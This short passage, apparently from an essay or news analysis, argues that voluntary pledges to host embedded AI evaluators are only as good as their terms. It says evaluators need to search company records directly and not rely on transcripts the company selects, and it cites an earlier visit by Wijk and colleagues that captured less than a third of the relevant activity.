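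These pledges are voluntary, and their value will depend on the terms. Embedded evaluators would need to be able to search the company's records themselves. If they can see only the transcripts the company selects, they will be in the same position as Wijk and colleagues on their first visit, who had records of less than a third of the relevant activity and no way of knowing it.
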